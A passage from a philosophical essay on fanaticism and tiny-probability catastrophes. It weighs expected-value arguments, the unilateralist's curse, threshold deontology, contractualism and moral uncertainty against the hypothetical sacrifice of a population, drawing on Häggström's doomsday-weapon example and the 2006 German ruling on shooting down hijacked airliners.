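The expected utility of every untried input is therefore undefined. If a computer can calculate the utility function, the sums converge only when utility is bounded. De Blanc extended the result to repeated choices in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009), using further assumptions, one of which he thought might not be plausible.

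De Blanc's result needs only a reasoner who gives some probability to every computable possibility, whereas the earlier paradoxes required a threat with a special pattern of death tolls. If the crew reasons this way and counts every death equally, it cannot compare attacking and refraining by their expected death tolls.

One response is to exclude some hypotheses, as a LessWrong user did in *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*. Another user replied that this breaks de Blanc's conditions, which require a positive probability for every computable rule that fits the data. The leverage penalty, which divides each hypothesis's probability by the number of people it puts at stake, breaks a different condition, because no general method can work out that number from a program that might run forever. With the penalty, no hypothesis contributes more expected deaths than its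 original probability, so the total is finite. But Yudkowsky's objection about evidence then applies again.

### A mugging without magic

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugging that relies on much more ordinary claims. In a pub, a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint of beer. The stranger points out that the Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years. With a billion people alive at any time, that leaves room for ten quadrillion future lives. He then says that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will end humanity, and that the brewery also develops vaccines but needs two more pounds for its electricity bill.

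Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and, if it is, gives the pint a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. Together these give a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion lives, or ten expected lives in exchange for the pint. He objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early anyway, but even a 99 per cent chance of that leaves a tenth of an expected life.

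The stranger then tells Pascal that every choice is like this. Taking one route to the shops might make him collide with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents an opposite story about the alternative, but the two stories need not be equally likely, and any difference in their probabilities decides which way he should go. The stranger adds that such a difference might even require Pascal to commit murder.

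Ten expected lives are enough to justify a pint, but far too few to justify killing fifteen billion people. The more troubling problem is that Pascal picks his tiny probabilities by feel. If he had said one in a trillion instead of one in a million for the brewery, the pint would have saved a hundred-thousandth of a life in expectation. He has no experience from which he could work out which number is right, although the whole decision depends on it.

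### Errors in the estimate

The crew at Huygens has a similar problem, because its attack might fail or make things worse. Let r again be the chance that the weapon works, and let s be the chance that the attack provokes an expansion that would not otherwise have happened. When p is small, the attack lowers the total risk only if s is less than about rp. With p at one in a million and r at 90 per cent, the crew must be confident that s is below 0.9 in a million, which is a lot of confidence to have in an untested weapon. A larger M does not strengthen the case for attacking, because it also increases the harm if the attack provokes an expansion.

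Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why a very small calculated risk can be misleading. The calculation assumes that the argument behind it is sound, and the chance that it isn't may be much larger than the risk itself. The full probability is

**P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)**.

Suppose an argument implies that the chance of an expansion is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed. If the expansion would have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening in that case, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk.

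Experts do make such mistakes. The American scientists who designed the Castle Bravo bomb, tested in 1954, assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. It was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

This point may help the adviser's case by making a tiny p larger, but it applies equally to her claim that the attack would reduce the risk. Suppose she calculates a reduction of one in a billion, and her argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if it is flawed, attacking raises the risk by one in a hundred thousand, perhaps because the explosion attracts another hostile species. Attacking then raises the overall risk by about nine in a billion. When the calculated reduction is this small, the expected harm from a flaw in the argument can outweigh it, even if a flaw is unlikely.

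### When it is better to wait

Destroying a planet is irreversible, while the crew can usually attack later if it waits. The risk of waiting is that a real threat may spread too far to stop.

Suppose p is one in a million, M is 10¹⁷ and the attack is certain to work if the threat has not yet spread. A test would take a week, during which a real threat has a 1 per cent chance of spreading out of control. The test misses 1 per cent of real threats and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases where there is no threat.

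| Policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Never attack | 100 billion |
| Attack now | 15 billion |
| Test first, and attack only after an alarm | 2.1 billion |

Waiting is much better than attacking now here, and it remains better unless the chance of losing control during the week exceeds about 14 per cent. Even after an alarm, the threat would have only about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being real, but the expected-value calculation would still favour attacking.

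A test is worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision. If M were 10¹⁹, even an all-clear would leave about 100 billion expected deaths, so a crew that minimises expected deaths would attack whatever the result.

If M is infinite, such a crew would not spare Huygens because of a test that only lowered the probability of the threat. But it might wait to improve the weapon. Suppose the weapon has a 30 per cent chance of failing now and a 10 per cent chance after a week of work. Waiting lowers the risk of an infinite loss if a real threat has less than about a 22 per cent chance of escaping during that week. So the president could argue for a delay even to someone who cares only about the infinite loss.

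Ord estimates that humanity would lose about one part in five billion of the reachable universe by waiting a year before spreading through space, and about 0.02 per cent by waiting a million years. He concludes that even a tiny improvement in the chance of success would justify a year's delay. These figures apply only if no rival is spreading in the meantime.

Evidence of a fast-moving threat may also arrive late. As Ord explains, a civilisation expanding towards us at half the speed of light would become visible only after it had covered half the distance. One expanding at nearly the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as we saw it. A crew that hears of a danger directly, as the crew at Huygens did, may have more time than one that must watch for it with telescopes.

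### When several people can act alone

At Huygens, only one ship has the weapon. If several crews had one, the sacrifice would go ahead as soon as any of them judged it worthwhile. Even if every crew meant well and judged carefully, the decision would fall to the crew with the most favourable view of the act, and that crew is especially likely to be mistaken. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

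Suppose the sacrifice is not worthwhile, and five crews each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it is. The chance that all five refrain is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one attacks. With twenty crews, the chance of at least one attack is 88 per cent.

If the crews can talk to one another and have time to vote, they could agree to attack only if at least three of the five are in favour. The chance of a mistaken attack then falls to about 0.9 per cent. If the sacrifice is right, and each crew has a 90 per cent chance of seeing this, a majority will approve it 99.1 per cent of the time.

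A crew that cannot contact the others can still learn from the fact that they have not attacked. Suppose it first thought an attack was as likely to be right as wrong, and that each crew has a 90 per cent chance of judging correctly. It now favours attacking but knows the other four have decided against it. The odds are then 729 to 1 that attacking is a mistake.

These figures assume that the crews err independently. If all five rely on the same faulty report about the aliens, they will tend to be wrong together, and a vote will offer little protection. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They might share their evidence and decide together, defer to an institution, or act only if their own estimate still favours acting after they account for the others'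 disagreement.

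## Whether a population may be killed for the sake of a total

Even if the president and her adviser agreed that destroying Huygens would lower the expected number of deaths, they could still disagree about whether anyone may kill a population for that reason.

### A doomsday weapon in Germany

The mathematician Olle Häggström gives an example in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016), which a commenter quotes in the online discussion *Is existential risk a useless category*. The head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is. Bostrom had argued that a minuscule reduction in the risk of human extinction can matter more than a million lives. Häggström writes that a president who accepted this argument might decide to kill everybody in Germany with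 nuclear weapons.

If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the roughly 83 million people in Germany. The attack has the better total only if we also count future generations. A later paper on the risks of AI, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), repeats the calculation using Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on this planet. The expected loss is then 10 billion lives, about 120 times the population of Germany. Häggström takes even the smaller figure of 8,000 very seriously, but he does not think such a calculation alone can settle which risks are permissible.

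Häggström's book first offers a practical reply. Annihilating Germany would probably raise the risk of a global nuclear war that ends humanity by more than one in a million, so the attack would defeat its own purpose. But he wonders whether world leaders would understand this. The reply also depends on the facts of the case, and doesn't cover a president who could destroy Germany without starting a wider war. In the end Häggström adopts an absolute constraint, writing that "there are things that you simply cannot do". Bergström (2016), reviewing the book in a Swedish philosophy journal, notices a similar tension. Häggström seems to accept that humanity should put almost all its resources into avoiding extinction, yet he also resists that conclusion.

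Haydn Belfield's *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism* answers a critic who used the German case against longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the far future. Belfield calls the case a classic objection to every theory that judges acts by their consequences, and points out that people can care about the far future without holding such a theory. That seems right. A commenter in the other discussion similarly mentions Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where people defend the bombing by appealing to others alive at the time. Counting people in the far future makes the number at stake much larger, so a very small probability is enough to produce the same conclusion.

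### What the sum leaves out

A count of expected deaths gives the same weight to a person the president kills and a person he fails to save, but most of us see a difference. A lifeguard who can reach only one group may leave one swimmer to drown while she saves five others, but she may not drown one to save five. If the president holds back and the weapon works, he has failed to prevent a killing, whereas if he attacks, he has killed 83 million people himself, almost certainly without preventing anything.

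It may also matter whether the deaths serve a purpose. According to the traditional doctrine of double effect, killing people as a means to an end is harder to justify than causing deaths that one foresees but does not need. A pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that the neighbours will die, would succeed just as well if they were away, but a pilot who bombs the neighbours to frighten their government would not. The deaths at Huygens are a side effect by this test, since the explosion would close the route even if the planet were empty. Germany is harder to classify, because the president needs only one man dead but aims at everybody, since any of them might be that man.

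This distinction protects the victims less than one might expect, because the doctrine permits a harmful side effect when the good at stake is in proportion to it. Anyone who measures proportion by expected deaths could then approve of destroying Huygens.

Consent would change the case more, but it is hard to obtain from a population. Häggström's 2025 paper opens with a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing them all. They can say no. When a project affects millions, giving everyone a veto would in effect ban it, and anything less leaves some people unable to opt out. Häggström thinks that democratic approval should replace individual consent when a whole society faces a risk. This works less well for a sacrifice, where some people bear all the harm. For example, if the rest of the world voted to destroy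 Germany, the Germans would not have consented.

Finally, the victims might have died anyway. The original inequality allows for this by counting (1 − p)N deaths instead of N, so a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe reduces the weight of each victim's death to a tenth. This reduction may not be justified when the victims are killed deliberately, since a man who shoots a patient with a week to live has still murdered him.

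### The hijacked airliner

Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, considered several of these points in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. Parliament had passed a law after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a January 2003 incident in which an armed man seized a small aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. The law, in force from 2005, let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if somebody meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. Six frequent flyers challenged it. The court struck the provision down, partly because the federal government had no power to use military weapons in this way, and partly because the law allowed the state to kill innocent passengers and crew.

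The Court based the second ground on the right to life together with human dignity, which forbids the state to treat a person as a mere object. The people on board can neither escape nor influence what happens, and the state would be killing them "as a means to save others". The Court uses "means" more broadly than the doctrine of double effect does, since the passengers' deaths do not themselves protect anyone on the ground. In the Court's sense, the inhabitants of Huygens would also be means.

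It then rejected the main attempts to justify the shooting:

- **Consent.** Nobody agrees to be shot down by boarding a plane, and the Court called the suggestion "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- **Certain death.** A person's life has the same protection however little of it remains. The authorities would also rarely know that the passengers were doomed.
- **Being part of the weapon.** To regard the passengers as part of the aircraft is to deny that they are people.
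- **Protecting those on the ground.** The state has a duty to protect them, but only by means that the constitution allows.

The Court gave weight to uncertainty. Pilots and cabin crew had told it that a minister would have to decide within minutes, on suspicion. In the Frankfurt case it became clear after about half an hour that the hijacker was a confused man acting alone, and he later landed without resisting arrest. But the Court did not suggest that better information would make the killing lawful.

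It took a different view of a plane carrying only the attackers. Holding them responsible for what they started respects them as people who make their own choices, and they can stop the attack or show that they are harmless by turning away. The dignity argument therefore protects people who have done nothing to cause the danger, but it would not protect Häggström's lunatic.

Lepsius, in a commentary on the case, takes the ruling to mean that the state may not weigh the lives in the plane against those in the target area. Some people had argued that individuals must give up their lives if nothing else can save the community and its legal order from destruction. This duty would come closest to a sacrifice case, but the Court did not decide whether it exists, because a hijacked plane does not threaten the survival of the state. It also did not decide how criminal law should treat someone who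 gave the order anyway.

### Constraints that give way

An absolute ban on killing innocent people applies even if everyone else is certain to die. Many philosophers find this unacceptable and prefer threshold deontology, on which a constraint holds only until enough is at stake. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends a view of this kind, which forbids killing an innocent person to save two others, but not to prevent a sufficiently terrible catastrophe.

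Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, objects that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If it is a thousand lives, killing one person is gravely wrong when it saves 999 people and permissible when it saves a thousand. Worse, a rescuer with 999 people in danger could push one more into danger, kill the innocent person, and save all thousand. Moore compares the first problem to the puzzle of how many stones make a heap. A vague threshold seems no worse than other vague boundaries, but making the threshold vague doesn't resolve the problem of adding people. If future lives count, a government could weaken the Germans' protection merely by planning to settle more planets, since this would raise M.

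Suppose the threshold is a ratio, so that each person killed must save more than k others in expectation. The attack on Germany is then permissible only when

**pM > kN**.

With p at one in a million and M at 10¹⁶, the attack saves about 120 lives in expectation for each one it takes. Requiring a ratio of a thousand would protect the Germans only while M stayed below about 8 × 10¹⁶. If M is infinite, the expected number of lives saved exceeds any finite multiple of the lives taken, for every positive p. Threshold deontologists who specify only how much must be at stake therefore protect nobody from being killed to prevent an infinite harm, however unlikely that harm is.

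Comparing the threshold with M alone would be even worse, because anyone could then override the constraint by describing a terrible enough catastrophe, however improbable. A more promising rule would also require that the killing lower the chance of the catastrophe by some minimum amount, such as one percentage point. That would protect the Germans however large M is.

But small risks accumulate. If a hundred countries each contained a lunatic with an independent 0.9 per cent chance of success, a president who considered them one at a time would never attack, and humanity would have about a 60 per cent chance of extinction. Häggström makes a similar point about AI companies. If a 2 per cent risk of extinction is acceptable for one new model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next. After a few dozen releases, extinction would be more likely than survival.

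Such a rule resembles the ones that led to Tarsney's cyclic preferences, but deontologists have a reply that was not available there. The cycle arises for someone who thinks each refusal gives a better prospect than the sacrifice would. A deontologist can refuse every time and still admit that the sacrifice would have been better, because she doesn't claim to be ranking prospects, though she still has to defend accepting the 60 per cent chance of extinction.

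### Prohibitions when the facts are uncertain

Absolute prohibitions also need a rule for probability, since we often don't know whether an act would break them. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting him, and we can't be sure whether he is doing it on purpose. Shooting him would stop a murderer if he is, but it would be the intentional killing of an innocent man if he isn't.

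If any chance of innocence made shooting wrong, the police could hardly ever shoot an attacker. A natural alternative is to prohibit shooting only when the chance of innocence is above some level, say 5 per cent. Suppose two skiers on different slopes each threaten ten people, and each has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. We may shoot each skier considered separately. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 per cent, so it seems that we may not shoot both. Smith and Jackson think this conflict is a serious difficulty for the view.

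The philosophers Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that deontology is concerned with individuals. Each skier has his own claim not to be killed if he is innocent, whether or not the other skier is innocent. So we should apply the 5 per cent test to each person separately, and two shots that are each permissible remain permissible together. This removes the contradiction, but it would also permit shooting all of twenty such skiers, even though there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one is innocent.

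The reply does not help the president in Häggström's case. If all he knows is that the lunatic is somewhere in Germany, each person there has about a one-in-83-million chance of being the man and is almost certainly innocent. A test applied to each person separately therefore rules out killing any of them. It could allow him to shoot a single suspect on strong evidence, which is roughly what most people would want.

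### Whether harms to different people add up

Another objection is that no one person suffers the total loss. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek described six people who will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, while the other five need a fifth of it each. Taurek denied that we must save the five, and said he would toss a coin to give everybody an equal chance. He reasoned that each of the five would lose one life, their own, and would be no worse off because four others died too.

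T. M. Scanlon's theory, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is less extreme. He argues that we should justify our conduct to each individual, so we should compare one person's complaint with another's rather than add complaints together. He imagines Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a football match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer's loss is comparable to his pain. When complaints are equally serious, though, Scanlon allows numbers to break the tie, so we may save five lives rather than one.

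This bears on the German case once we decide how to treat risk. One approach, known as ex ante contractualism, discounts each complaint by its probability. If the attack is certain to prevent the catastrophe, it raises each German's chance of death from p to 1, a loss of 1 − p. It lowers everybody else's from p to zero, a gain of p. No complaint against the attack is stronger than the complaints against holding back unless

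**1 − p > p**,

which is true whenever p is below one half. At one in a million, a German's complaint is about a million times stronger than anyone else's. M does not appear in the comparison, so infinitely many potential victims would make no difference.

The protection may be too strong. If the chance of extinction were 49 per cent, each German would still have a slightly stronger complaint than each person elsewhere, and nearly 4 billion expected deaths among those now alive could not outweigh it. Suppose instead that 8 billion people each run an independent one-in-a-million risk of dying from a disease, and the only way to protect them is to withhold treatment from one patient, who will then certainly die. If the patient is treated, about 8,000 other people will die. Discounting each person's complaint by the low risk gives these deaths almost no weight, merely because nobody knows in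 advance who the victims will be.

The other approach, ex post contractualism, considers the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. Each victim of the disease then has as strong a complaint as the patient, and since the 8 billion outnumber the patient, this approach favours protecting them. But if we never discounted a complaint for being unlikely, we would have to ban air travel, since a plane will eventually crash into someone on the ground, who loses far more than any passenger gains.

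The disease and the doomsday weapon each produce 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive. But the disease will almost certainly kill thousands of people, while the weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody and will otherwise kill nobody. A person who rejects ex ante contractualism because it ignores the victims of the disease can therefore still say that after an attack on Germany, the Germans would almost certainly be the only people with a complaint. This seems the better way to resist the sacrifice, although it requires giving less weight to deaths that would all happen together, and someone who especially fears extinction would give them more.

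### When the president is unsure which theory is right

The president may find both the total and the constraint plausible. One proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. For each option, we take the strength of our reasons for it under each theory, weight that by our confidence in the theory, and add up the results. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. They defend it, but acknowledge that it has its own problem of fanaticism.

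In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a slightly harmful lie. He is 99 per cent confident in utilitarianism, on which the lie is clearly right, and 1 per cent confident in an absolutist theory on which lying is never permissible. If the wrong of lying is infinite on the absolutist theory, his 1 per cent confidence in it is enough to rule out the lie. The same reasoning would rule out killing the population of Germany for any finite M, even if the president were almost certain that only totals matter.

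The philosopher Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested either accepting such verdicts or giving absolutist theories an infinitely small probability. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. They argue that it would be overconfident to rule out a theory that serious philosophers have held. Accepting the verdicts doesn't solve the problem either, because Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which failing to save lives is infinitely wrong. Every option then has infinite stakes in both directions, so its expected value is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The same problem arises for a president who gives some credence to an infinite M and some to an infinite prohibition on killing.

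MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that infinite stakes cause the same trouble when we are uncertain about ordinary facts, and that whatever solves one problem will probably solve the other. They also suggest two remedies specific to moral theories.

One response is to deny that absolutism measures how wrong a lie is. The theory may only rank options, in which case we can use a voting method called the Borda rule. Each theory gives an option points equal to the number of alternatives it ranks below that option minus the number it ranks above, and we weight the points by our confidence in the theory. If we treat every theory this way, a president with two options chooses the one favoured by the theories in which he has more total confidence. A 1 per cent credence, whether in absolutism or in a theory that compares totals, is then no longer enough on its own to decide whether he destroys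 Germany.

The other remedy is to change the scale on which we compare the two theories. We assumed that they agree about the value of saving a life, which made the wrong of lying infinite. We could instead assume that they agree about how bad a lie is. Saving lives is then infinitely unimportant to the absolutist, and matters only for breaking ties. MacAskill and colleagues find the first scale more natural, but think that Doug should give some credence to each. Even a small credence in the second is enough for lying to be the better choice.

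This result is sensible in Doug's case but alarming in Germany's. On the second scale, killing 83 million people is equally bad under both theories, and under utilitarianism the 10 billion expected lives matter about 120 times as much. The president should then attack if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is more than about 1/120 of his credence in absolutism. If M were a thousand times larger, 1/120,000 would be enough. So the remedy stops a slight credence in absolutism from determining the choice, but lets a slight credence in utilitarianism determine it when M is large enough.

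The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, embraces a conclusion of this sort about rival views of risk. Suppose you think it equally likely that value has an upper limit and that it has none. He compares three offers:

- A: 50,000 units of value if there is a limit.
- B: 10 billion units if there is no limit.
- C: a one-in-a-googol chance of infinite value if there is no limit.

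B seems better than A, since it offers far more value with the same probability. He argues that we should also prefer C to B, because a fanatic would, and both options yield value only if value has no limit. By transitivity, C is better than A. He thinks the argument works even for someone who considers fanaticism very unlikely to be true.

The argument depends on the step from A to B, which assumes that a unit of value means the same under both theories. In the comments, Michael O'Connor objects that value is not a commodity we can count on one scale across all theories. Bentham's Bulldog answers that he needs only some clear comparisons between the theories, not a shared unit. But he doubts that his argument extends to constraints on killing, because deontologists and consequentialists value fundamentally different things.

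Tarsney (2017) argues in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that the content of moral theories should determine how we compare and combine them. That seems promising here. A philosopher who believes that the Germans' lives may not be traded for any benefit does not thereby assign them infinite value, and it would be strange to represent her view that way just so we can multiply that value by 1 per cent.

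When moral theories share no scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend adjusting them so that the strengths of the reasons they assign have the same variance, a measure of spread. They also use this method for views on which almost nothing is comparable, such as the view that we can never compare one person's wellbeing with another's. Without this adjustment, if we filled in the missing comparisons in every possible way and put them all on the utilitarian's scale, even a 0.01 per cent credence in that view would leave us unable to say that saving a hundred lives is better than curing a stranger's headache.

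If the president applied the method to his two options alone, the gap between them would be equally large under each theory, and he would again follow whichever side he found more credible. A larger finite M would not increase the influence of the theory on which M counts. But rescaling cannot make an infinite gap finite, so the method cannot handle a theory on which M is infinite or killing is infinitely wrong.
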